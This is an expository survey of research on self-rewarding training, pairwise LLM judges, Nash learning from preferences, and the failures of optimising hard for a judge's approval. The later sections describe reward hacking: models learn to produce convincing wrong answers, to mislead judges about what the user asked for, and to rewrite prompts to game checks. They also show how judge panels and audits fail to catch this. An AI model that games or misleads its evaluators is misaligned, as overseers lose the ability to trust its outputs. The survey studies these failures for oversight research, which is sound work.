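Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had one model both write and judge answers. They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 answers written by people and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each from 0 to 5. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became the winner and loser in a pair for Direct Preference Optimization, unless their scores tied. The model trained on these pairs then repeated the process.

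GPT-4 compared the model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's on the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval. The model's win rate rose from 9.9% before this self-training to 15.4% after one round and 20.4% after two. Its rankings of answers also moved closer to people's. But the method didn't help with mathematics or logical reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues concluded that it mainly taught the model to use its existing knowledge better. This fits the earlier evidence that judges have the most trouble with answers they would have to work out themselves.

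Moonshot AI used pairwise comparisons to train Kimi K2, a large open model from 2025. For tasks such as creative writing, where no program can check the answer, Kimi K2 wrote several responses and then ranked them by comparing pairs. Its instructions for judging included general principles, rules meant to stop it from gaming the reward, and criteria that people had written for particular kinds of task. The ranking served as the reward for reinforcement learning. *Focal Reward* (2026) takes a similar approach with a separate judge, comparing every pair of responses in both orders and averaging the judge's scores on each criterion.

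Moonshot also kept training Kimi K2's judging on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, so the judge had an outside reward even though the writing tasks did not. The aim was to keep the judge accurate as the model's answers changed, and to help it apply what it learned from these tasks to those without checkable answers.

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (*Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, 2026) measured how accurate such a judge has to be. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to give safe answers, with GPT-5 as the standard of correctness. At the start, 84.8% of the model's verdicts on its own answers matched GPT-5's. Three rounds of self-training raised the quality of its answers from 89.9% to 92.2%.

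The researchers then reversed some of the correct verdicts. With initial agreement at 80.6%, quality hardly changed, and at 72.1% it fell by 13.3 points. At 17.0%, when most verdicts were wrong, quality fell to 11.6%. Another model had different thresholds, so these figures don't give a general standard.

Much of the damage came from updating the judge along with the model. Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment with the original model as a fixed judge. The first update was the same in both versions. When initial agreement was 72.1%, quality fell another 12.8 points over the next two rounds if the judge was updated, but only 0.1 points if it stayed fixed. Training on bad verdicts made the judge worse, so it produced more of them. A fixed judge seems safer unless something outside the loop keeps correcting the judge, as the checkable tasks did for Kimi K2.

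Training on a majority vote rewards whichever answer is already the most common, so the model becomes overconfident and its answers lose variety. *On the Evolution of Language Models without Labels* proposes also rewarding solutions whose reasoning differs from the others. When Qwen3-4B-Base was trained without labels on one year's AIME problems, this method raised accuracy on the next year's problems from 4.6% to 16.4%, and the chance that at least one of 16 attempts was correct from 18.5% to 37.9%. Unlike a vote, a pairwise judge could in principle favour a correct minority answer, but only if it identifies that answer as correct.

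### A policy that no rival beats

Direct Preference Optimization still assumes the Bradley–Terry model, so it can't represent preferences that form a cycle. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, drop the assumption and define the goal by wins alone. A *policy* is a model seen as a rule for choosing answers, with a probability for each. They look for:

π* = argmax over π of the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′)

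The best policy is the one that does best against its toughest opponent. If two players both use it, they are at a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither can gain by switching to another policy. No rival beats this policy more than half the time. It is the von Neumann winner again, applied to a whole model instead of a pool of candidates.

Suppose three groups of users, nearly equal in size, have preferences that together form a cycle among three answers. A reward model gives one answer a slightly higher reward than the others, and a language model trained to maximise that reward always gives that answer. A small change in the size of the groups could make the language model always give a different answer instead. The Nash policy gives each answer about a third of the time, and its probabilities change gradually with the size of the groups.

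In training, the current policy writes one answer and an opponent writes another. A preference model estimates the chance that the first answer wins, and that estimate is the reward. The preference model can start as a language model prompted to pick the better answer. In one version, the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the original one. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a mathematical review, cites a 59.8% win rate for this method on a summarisation task, against the same model trained with a reward model. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* describes a later version in which the policy plays against itself.

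Newer results are larger, but their causes are harder to identify. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) tested Direct Nash Optimization, which combines the Nash goal with the loss above. After three rounds, Llama 3.1 8B won 45.3% of comparisons with GPT-4o, up from 31.7%, and Mistral 7B won 18.4%, up from 6.8%. These figures correct for the judge's bias toward long answers.

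In theory, the average of all the policies from an ideal version of the training approaches the Nash equilibrium. Instead of collecting comparisons, the practical version rates each answer separately against a rubric and uses the ratings to estimate which answers would win. It also adds an answer from GPT-4o to each set of candidates. Leaving out these answers, ignoring pairs from earlier rounds, and accepting only pairs that GPT-4o's answer won each lowered the win rate by 6 to 10 points. Varying the number of the model's own answers per prompt from one to seven changed the win rate by at most 2.1 points.

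Some of the gain therefore came from imitating a stronger model. GPT-4o also rated the answers during training and judged the final comparisons, and a judge tends to favour models trained on its output. As a partial check, Tsai and colleagues replaced GPT-4o as the rater with a larger open model from the same family as the model being trained. Llama kept 62% of its gain and Mistral 82%. GPT-4o was still the final judge, and each result comes from a single training run.

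### Ranking attempts that fail the same test

The best argument given earlier for using preferences on right-or-wrong tasks was that a judge could rank the failures. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea in training. It used reinforcement learning to train models to fix issues in software projects, with a reward of 1 for a fix that passed the tests and 0 for one that didn't. This kind of training compares each attempt's reward with those of other attempts at the same task, so if every attempt fails, the rewards are all equal and the model learns nothing from them.

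In their method, the model compares failed attempts in pairs and picks the one that made more progress, for example by searching the right part of the code or making a plausible edit. It also labels each preference as slight, clear or strong. A Bradley–Terry fit converts these judgments into rewards between −0.15 and 0.15. A passing attempt gets a reward of 1, so failed attempts always receive less than passing ones.

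After 400 training steps, Qwen3-14B fixed 34.7% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 32.1% when it trained on test results alone. On the newer issues of SWE-bench-Live, the figures were 8.1% and 6.3%. Qwen3-32B improved by only 1.1 points on SWE-bench Verified, within the variation between evaluation runs. Random rewards in the same range did not reproduce the gains, so the rankings must have contained useful information.

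However, the judge saw the correct fix for each issue while comparing the attempts. The experiment shows that ranking failures can help a model learn when the judge knows the solution. A judge without the solution would have to guess which failures were close to it.

### Training one model to solve and to judge

Singh and colleagues trained a model's judging directly. Their method, V1-PairRL, is the training counterpart of V1-Infer, which ranks a model's solutions by comparing them in pairs. One model learns both jobs at once, with a combined goal:

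J = J_gen + λ J_verify

The first part rewards the model for writing programs that pass every test, and the second for judging pairs of programs accurately. The constant λ sets the weight of the second part. The pairs come from the model's own latest solutions, so it is always trained on the kind of program it will have to judge.

For each pair, the model gives both programs a score v between 0 and 1. The tests supply the right score y, which is 1 for a correct program and 0 for an incorrect one. The reward for judging is:

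reward = ½ × the sum of (1 − |v − y|) over the two programs, counting only scores with |v − y| ≤ 0.2

Scoring a correct program 0.9 and an incorrect one 0.1 earns 0.9. The 0.2 limit prevents what Singh and colleagues call the "safe bet" collapse. Without it, a judge that scored every program 0.5 would be guaranteed half the maximum reward, even if it couldn't tell correct programs from incorrect ones. With the limit, a score of 0.5 earns nothing, so the judge has to give scores closer to 0 or 1 to earn any reward.

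A second collapse involves both writing and judging. If the judge trains on pairs of incorrect programs, the model can get an easy reward by writing empty programs and correctly scoring them as failures. Using only pairs with at least one correct program prevents this. But a problem on which every attempt fails then can't contribute to the judge's training, so the judge gets the least practice on the hardest problems.

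The experiments used Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 24,000 programming problems. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model wrote eight solutions per problem, while with V1-PairRL it wrote four solutions and made four judgments. The V1-PairRL model trained on half as many solutions, but its accuracy on a single attempt was 2.9 points higher on one version of LiveCodeBench, 2.7 points higher on another and 8.7 points higher on CodeContests. Learning to find mistakes in programs may have helped the model avoid them.

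V1-PairRL also beat a version trained to score each program separately. When each model used the judging method it had learned to choose among 16 of its own solutions, V1-PairRL led by 6.5 to 7.3 points on the three benchmarks. Training the judge on the original model's solutions instead of the latest ones gave worse results.

Both parts of the reward depend on tests with known answers. The results are therefore evidence that training can produce a better judge, which can later work without tests, but not that a model can improve from its own verdicts alone.

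### Winning more comparisons with worse answers

Better judges can't remove every limit, because even a perfect verdict doesn't show how much better the winning answer is. Suppose two policies, A and B, each answer ten inputs, and answer quality ranges from 0 to 1.

| Policy | Quality on six inputs | Quality on the other four | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.66 |

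A wins six of the ten comparisons, but B is much better on average. More comparisons would give the same six wins and four losses. Now suppose A wins the six by 0.9 to 0.1 and loses the other four by 0.5 to 0.6. The verdicts are identical, but A averages 0.74 and B only 0.30. Any method that uses only the verdicts must make the same choice in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, use essentially this argument to prove that no training method based only on comparisons can always find the best model. In their proof, two models differ on two prompts, each model is better on one, and the comparisons don't show which prompt matters more. Such trade-offs occur in practice. When Whitfill and Slocum trained a model with Direct Preference Optimization, the average loss fell, but 27 of the 100 examples they tracked had a higher loss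 at the end than at the start.

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, calculate how large the loss can be. They treat a language model as a fixed set of strategies learned in its original training, such as answering directly or going back to check earlier steps. Further training only changes which strategy the model uses for each input. The model can't recognise the best strategy for every input, so it has to use the same one for many inputs that look alike to it.

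They prove that for any such model and any method that learns only from comparisons, there is some measure of quality for which:

best attainable average quality / average quality after training ≥ c × √(number of strategies)

Here c is a constant. With 100 times as many strategies, the possible loss is ten times as large. The result holds even if the comparisons are unlimited, free of errors and collected during training. It describes the worst case, so the loss on a typical task may be smaller.

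The proof treats inputs as voters and strategies as candidates in an election, where each input votes for the strategies that give it better answers. A ranked ballot doesn't show how strongly a voter feels, so a compromise candidate who would be best for the voters as a whole can lose.

A judge that makes random errors can do better than a perfect one, because its win rates can reflect how far apart the answers are in quality. If the judge in the example follows the Bradley–Terry model with these qualities as utilities, A wins only 52% of the comparisons on the first six inputs, where the answers are close, and 31% on the other four. Over all ten inputs A wins 44%, so B correctly comes out ahead.

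This works only if errors become rarer at the right rate as the gap grows. Zhao and colleagues prove that if each answer's chance of winning is instead proportional to its quality, the worst-case loss grows with the number of strategies rather than with its square root. Whitfill and Slocum add that two improvements can be equally obvious but differ in importance. Removing a spelling mistake and removing dangerous medical advice would have almost the same win rate, because nearly everyone would prefer the corrected answer in each case.

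Zhao and colleagues suspect that this limit helps explain why training on preferences has improved reasoning less than training on checkable answers has. Backtracking to check earlier steps can correct an answer to a hard problem, but it wastes time on an easy one. They took 50 mathematics and reasoning questions and found two correct answers to each, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, as judge, chose the direct answer in a large majority of cases. Training on such choices would discourage backtracking, even if backtracking produced more correct answers overall.

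That experiment shows a judge's preference only when both answers are correct, so it leaves out the questions where backtracking changes whether the answer is correct. If the judge had called equally correct answers a tie, those questions would have decided the result.

### When the order is enough

The limit doesn't apply to choosing one output for one problem, because the best candidate ranks first whether it leads by a little or a lot. It also wouldn't apply to A and B if the model could tell the two groups of inputs apart. Comparisons would then be enough to find the policy that uses A on the six and B on the four, which averages 0.72. The problem arises when one policy has to treat inputs the same way even though they need different treatment. The same problem arises when searching for a prompt that has to work on many inputs, because comparisons can favour a prompt that wins often by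 small margins.

Binary correctness also removes the limit if the verdicts are perfect and the judge records a tie whenever two answers are both right or both wrong. Every win then has the same size, and:

A's wins − B's wins = A's correct answers − B's correct answers

In the earlier example of two prompts with 70% and 60% accuracy, the better prompt would then win exactly 10 percentage points more often than the other. With more than two policies, the same calculation ranks them all by accuracy, so no cycles can occur.

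Real judges rarely meet these conditions, partly because they seldom declare a tie. If the judge has to pick a winner when both answers are correct, its stylistic preferences affect the count again. The formula also weights every question equally, so a policy could win by getting more trivia questions right even if it gets more medical questions wrong, which its users may not want.

For other tasks, Zhao and colleagues mention the related remedy of asking the judge to declare a tie unless one answer is much better. In the example, A's six narrow wins would become ties and B would win four to zero. The researchers consider this suitable only for a narrow set of tasks, where success is nearly a yes-or-no matter.

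### Adding a few ratings

The more general remedy is to collect some cardinal information, such as ratings of how good an answer is or how much better the winner is. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory showing that a small number of ratings keeps the loss below a constant factor, however many strategies there are. The number needed grows with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies, so going from 10 strategies to 1,000 takes nine times as many ratings. This number is per voter, which here means per input, so the total can still be large.

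In the example, rating both policies' answers on one input from each group would be enough to show that A's wins are narrow and B's are wide. But this works only if the ratings use the same scale for every input, and language-model judges are poor at that when they score answers separately.

Whitfill and Slocum tried to solve the scale problem by showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking how much they would pay to get the better one. A person who would pay $5 for one improvement and $1 for another values the first five times as much. Five people gave more than 25,000 judgments, and asking for an amount added roughly 6% to 10% to the time per pair. To allow for people who name higher amounts in general, the researchers divided each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation.

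They then changed the loss in Direct Preference Optimization so that the gap between the two implied rewards has to match the stated payment w:

loss = (β log(π(y′|x) / π_ref(y′|x)) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) − w)²

Here w is the payment for getting answer y′ instead of y. A large w pushes the probabilities of the two answers far apart, and a small w moves them only slightly. The usual loss counts each case as one win.

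In a small test, people chose between two models that differed on only three prompts. The version trained on payments selected the model people preferred in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for the usual method. In a second test, using exact quality differences from a reward model gave a 50% higher average reward than using only the verdicts. That is a best case, because real ratings contain errors.

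The third test used the real payments to train a chatbot. The two methods agreed with people's preferences about equally often, in 51.6% and 51.1% of pairs. When the researchers gave more weight to pairs with larger payments, training on payments scored 56.7% and the other method 52.8%. On differences of style, training on payments did worse, scoring 55.6% against 66.7%. It is meant to give up small improvements in order to get the important ones right.

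All of these ratings came from people or from a trained reward model. The payments were also hypothetical, and people may name different amounts when they don't have to pay. A language-model judge could answer the same question, and some judges already output a strength with each preference. But V1-Infer uses these strengths only to rank solutions to the same problem, and Wu, Zhao and colleagues rescale their rankings separately for each task. The remedy requires a "strong" preference on one input to mean the same as a "strong" preference on another, and neither method tests whether it does.

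## What goes wrong when a search optimises hard for the judge's approval?

A judge can strongly prefer an answer for a bad reason. A search optimises for whatever the judge favours, so if that includes anything besides quality, a longer search can win more approval without producing a better answer.

### How selection magnifies a small bias

In a simple model, the judge's utility for a candidate is its true quality plus a bias term:

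u = q + b

Suppose quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One candidate in 100 has some feature, such as an authoritative tone, that adds 3 to b and nothing to q. Every other candidate has b = 0. The judge makes no random errors, so the candidate with the highest u always wins. The table gives averages over many searches.

| Candidates | Winner's quality, unbiased judge | Winner's quality, biased judge | Biased judge's utility for the winner | Winners with the feature |
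| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 2% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.63 | 2.10 | 16% |
| 200 | 2.75 | 1.50 | 3.55 | 68% |

With two candidates, the judge's bias towards the feature changes only about 1% of verdicts, so a test on random pairs would probably miss it. A pool of 200 contains, on average, two candidates with the feature, and one of them usually wins. Increasing the pool from 20 candidates to 200 makes the winner look much better to the judge but slightly lowers its true quality.

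More comparisons wouldn't help, because a Bradley–Terry fit estimates u and can't separate q from b. A search that builds on its winners could do worse than the table suggests, since new candidates may copy the feature until it is no longer rare. Other biases do less damage. If b varied across all candidates on a bell curve half as wide as quality's, the winner among 200 would still average 2.46 in quality.

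Karlekar and colleagues expect Duel-Evolve to amplify the judge's biases, such as a preference for confidence over correctness, especially in summaries, dialogue and creative writing. Asking the MathBench judge for the "most convincing" reasoning encourages that preference. They didn't measure this amplification, but the search's high accuracy shows that the convincing answers to those questions were usually correct.

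### What judges reward besides quality

Researchers have known since at least 2023 that judges tend to favour longer answers. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared how judges and people rate the verbosity of the same texts. The judges' ratings correlated with raw length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for the people's ratings. This shows that judges rely much more than people do on length, an easily counted feature, although the experiment measured how judges perceive length and not whether they prefer it.

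Confident or flattering wording can also reverse a judge's verdict, as Tripathi and colleagues found. Code, too, can look better to a judge than it is. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a code library that contained working passwords and silently discarded every error. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 and praised its error handling as defensive. Another program never released the memory it used, so it would eventually crash. The judge gave it 4 for robustness, while a human expert gave it 1.

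Judges also favour their own outputs. This is hard to measure because a model's own answers may really be better, as *Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) deals with this by comparing the rank a judge gives its own answer with the rank outside judges give that answer. In its tests on medical questions, all eight judges ranked their own answers more favourably than the outside judges did. Seven still did so without a scoring rubric, so the rubric wasn't the cause. Hiding which model wrote each answer made little difference, and judges favoured answers from related models about as much as their own.

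If one model writes every candidate, as in Duel-Evolve, the judge can't favour one candidate over another because of who wrote it. Self-preference matters more when several models supply candidates, or when the judge compares the finished output with another system's. It may also grow during a search. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) describes earlier work in which a model's preference for its own text increased as it repeatedly refined that text.

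People can deliberately write text that wins a judge's approval whatever its quality, but a search can also find such text without anyone intending it.

### When approval rises and quality doesn't

Researchers first studied this problem with reward models. In 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used one model as the standard of true quality and optimised for the score of a second model trained to imitate it. The second model's score kept rising after the first model's score had started to fall. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (Kim, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which a model revised essays using its own evaluations, and its scores drifted away from people's scores.

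In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) found a similar result from selection alone. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 LiveCodeBench problems, then accepted or rejected each one without running it. Of programs picked at random, the model accepted about 47%, and 27% passed the hidden tests. When Zhou picked from the accepted programs in each set of 16, approval rose to about 88%, but only 29% passed. The model judged each program separately, so a pairwise judge might have chosen better among the accepted programs.

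Zhou also trained Qwen3-4B on its own verdicts. The model answered school mathematics questions from GSM8K and judged its answers. The accepted and rejected answers became the pairs for Direct Preference Optimization. After two rounds, the model approved 94% of its answers, up from 72%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%.

The wrong answers had become more convincing. Their number had hardly changed after training, but a frozen copy of the original judge also accepted many more of them. The accepted mistakes were neatly presented but arithmetically wrong. They were shorter on average than before, so a penalty for length wouldn't have caught them. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of approved ones, the judge's approval didn't become inflated.

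The model's accuracy was low because Zhou made it answer with little reasoning. When it could reason at length, it started at 84% accuracy, and the gap between approval and accuracy after training was only 9 percentage points, compared with 74 when it reasoned little. The gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers. The outcome also varied between runs, and with a Gemma model in place of Qwen, approval became inflated in three of five.

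Optimising hard for a judge's approval can make outputs worse even when the judge only compares pairs. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, treated gpt-oss-120b as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to imitate it. One pairwise judge matched the standard's verdict on 90.0% of test pairs. When they used its verdicts to train Llama 3.1 8B, the smaller judge's approval rose while gpt-oss-120b's fell. Judges that scored answers separately produced the same pattern. Larger judges delayed the fall, but neither they nor a penalty for moving away from the original model prevented it.

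Wahi saw the effect in a search for better prompts. A judge checked whether a system's explanations of contract problems matched those of human reviewers. The judge favoured certain legal terms, so the search rewrote the prompt to put them in every explanation. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system was no more precise at finding problems.

In other cases the judge fails to stop damage that something else causes. Kim had Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite convert images of tables into code, then revise the result seven times using its own scores and lists of errors. On 476 financial tables, accuracy fell from 0.792 to 0.772, and on 272 tables from other documents it hardly changed. In a test on 99 of the financial tables, accuracy fell just as much without the judge's comments, so the repeated rewriting probably caused the loss. Some revisions were better than the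 first version, but the judge couldn't reliably identify them.

### Prompts that game their criteria

Singhal and colleagues looked for prompts that meet their criteria in ways the user wouldn't want, which they call prompt hacking. In one example, the user asked for at least 50 sentences, and the optimiser changed this to exactly 65. In others, it banned words the user had never mentioned. Such changes make a response more likely to pass the automatic checks but restrict it unnecessarily.

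GPT-4.1 flagged 37% of the prompts produced by PrefPO, the paper's own method, and 86% of those produced by TextGrad. For a version of PrefPO that made only small edits, it flagged 31%. It also flagged 12.8% of the original prompts, which no optimiser had changed, so the difference between the methods is more reliable than the percentages themselves.

Singhal and colleagues suggest that comparisons encourage more cautious edits, and that revising the losing prompt, as PrefPO does, stops bad changes from accumulating. They did not test either explanation separately. No people checked the flags either, so the result depends on another language-model judge.

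### What other judges can detect

The simplest safeguard is to have different models judge the finished output. Wu and colleagues did this for the Prompt Duel Optimizer because Llama 3.3 had both guided the search and scored the results. They took ten prompts from their method and ten from Xiang and colleagues' simpler search. Five judges then scored the same saved answers to search-engine questions against reference answers.

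| Judge | Prompt Duel Optimizer | Simpler search | Lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3, the original judge | 4.68 | 4.50 | 0.18 |
| Mistral Large | 4.61 | 4.49 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o | 4.60 | 4.41 | 0.19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.45 | 4.25 | 0.20 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 4.58 | 4.49 | 0.09 |

The method kept its lead with all four new judges, so preferences specific to Llama don't explain the lead. The reference answers make this stronger evidence than a simple preference would be. But the judges could still all prefer a certain style, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their search may favour styles the judge prefers.

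Liu and colleagues instead changed the judge used during the search, keeping Qwen3-8B as the agent but replacing it as pairwise validator with Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemma-4. The best of their six variants matched or beat full-reward GEPA on all four tasks with Haiku and on three with Gemma-4. Choosing the best of six overstates the method's performance here too. Adaptive Focus alone matched or beat GEPA on three tasks with Haiku and two with Gemma-4. The final scores came from labelled test questions, so a prompt that only won the validator's approval would not have raised them. The swap therefore shows that the gains don't depend on a model judging its own work.

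The search can also use a panel of judges. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) found that combining several judgments and stating task-specific criteria gave nearly all the available gains in accuracy on a fixed benchmark. Answers that a model has learned to make convincing are much harder to judge. Zhou had judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families assess the answers from the GSM8K experiment, and counted an answer as accepted only if all three agreed. In the most favourable of three runs, the panel still accepted 55% of the wrong answers after training.

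The three judges' shared errors partly explain why the panel accepted wrong answers. Before training, the panel accepted 44% of them. If each judge had made mistakes at the same rate but independently of the others, all three would have accepted only 24%. After training, the panel accepted 55%, compared with 47% if the mistakes had been independent. By then each judge accepted most wrong answers by itself, although only the Qwen judge had been used in training.

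The panel's unanimous approval was weak evidence that an answer was correct, even though its three judges came from different model families. Before training, 21% of all answers were correct, compared with 31% of those the panel accepted unanimously. After training, the figures were 20% and 23%.

The problem got worse when Zhou rewarded the model for satisfying all three judges. The share of wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a larger Qwen judge, which had played no part in the training, also rose, from 56% to 85%.

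In an even more misleading case of agreement, Liu, Yu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with a pairwise judge that reasoned before each verdict, and the standard judge's approval rose too. On a public benchmark that uses GPT-4.1 as judge, the small model scored 90.8% in creative writing, just below the much stronger o3 at 92.4%. It had learned to write outputs that misled judges about what the user had asked for. All three judges approved of these outputs, and the researchers discovered the problem only by reading them.

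### Having the judge answer first

A better safeguard against convincing mistakes is to have the judge write down its own answer before it assesses the candidate. Zhou's original judge sometimes recalculated the answer when told to, but it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers after training. When it had to write its own answer first, with the candidate still in view, it accepted only 1.2%. Solving the problem without seeing the candidate worked about as well. Training on these blind solutions also prevented the inflated approval, though it didn't make the model more accurate.

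This worked so well partly because the judge could reason at length, while the model writing the answers could not. When the judge solved the problems itself, it was right 93% of the time. In the programming experiment, where the judge had no such advantage, answering first made Qwen3-1.7B a slightly worse judge. An 8B judge did better, but its approval still exceeded the true pass rate by 23 points, down from 38, when it chose from 16 programs. The method also needs answers that a program can check for a match, so it doesn't yet extend to essays or open-ended research.

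### Human checks, small audits and early stopping

Wu and colleagues also asked ten graduate students to compare answers from the two prompt searches. The students saw 20 pairs in which Llama had scored the two answers differently, and they didn't know which method had produced which answer. On average, 87% of them preferred the answer that Llama had scored higher. The test can detect a judge whose preferences differ sharply from people's, but not a mistake that the students and the judge both overlook. It also excluded pairs with equal scores.

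Labelled examples give more direct evidence, provided that they come from the end of the search. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses a judge's known error rates to correct its estimates. In the simplest version of this idea, a is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and w the share of wrong ones:

estimated accuracy = (approval rate − w) / (a − w)

Before Zhou's training, the judge approved correct answers at a rate of a = 0.964 and wrong answers at a rate of w = 0.651. An auditor who measured these rates then and applied them to the final approval rate of 0.938 would have estimated 92% accuracy, but true accuracy was 20%. The old rates no longer applied because training had changed the answers.

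Even 20 labelled final answers would be enough to detect a gap that large. Small gains are harder to confirm, because an accuracy measured on 20 answers has a standard error of up to 11 percentage points. In Wahi's largest contract test, an optimised prompt raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. The held-out gain is only two cases, though Wahi considers the result good evidence that the improvement generalises.

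An audit also loses its value if the search learns from it. Wahi tuned a judge of code quality on 15 software directories until it matched human experts' scores on 80% of them. On all 54 directories, it matched only 51.9% of the reference scores, which implies about 41% on the 39 it hadn't been tuned on. Part of that drop may be because a model, rather than people, produced the reference scores for those 39.

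Stopping early limits how far a search can exploit a bias. On MathBench, it would have given up little of Duel-Evolve's gains, most of which came early. But the judge's approval is a poor guide to when to stop, because it keeps rising after quality has started to fall. Kim tried accepting a revision only if its score rose by a set margin, and stopping once the judge found no errors. Neither rule improved on the first version for both sets of tables. On the financial tables, the only margins that prevented harm were so large that every revision was rejected. Fixing a budget in advance avoids relying on the judge, but choosing a good one requires labelled results from similar tasks.

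### Supervising work that people cannot check

Preference-guided search needs no answer key, so it seems well suited to *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising models whose work people can't fully check. The search gives the model a direction for improvement but no independent evidence that the result is good. For example, a judge's approval of a proof would rise whether the proof became sound or its errors only became harder to spot.

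The risk is greatest on difficult tasks, where most of the answers a search can choose from are wrong and people are least able to tell which convincing ones are correct. Asking people to approve the final result doesn't solve this. Zhou cites earlier studies in which people, like models, sometimes preferred well-written answers to correct ones, and in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead their evaluators.

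Independent evidence has to come from a check the search hasn't optimised for, such as a proof checker or a laboratory result. Where no such check exists, debate may help, because it sets a second model to point out the first one's errors. Zhou cites a 2024 study in which weak judges supervised stronger models better with a debate than with a single adviser. Zhou's experiments don't test debate, so they don't show whether it would catch mistakes that a search has made convincing.

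Supervisors can also run the same search on problems whose answers they know but hide from the judge, and measure how far the judge's approval diverges from accuracy. The gap could be larger on the real task if it is harder, and the judge's approval would not reveal this.
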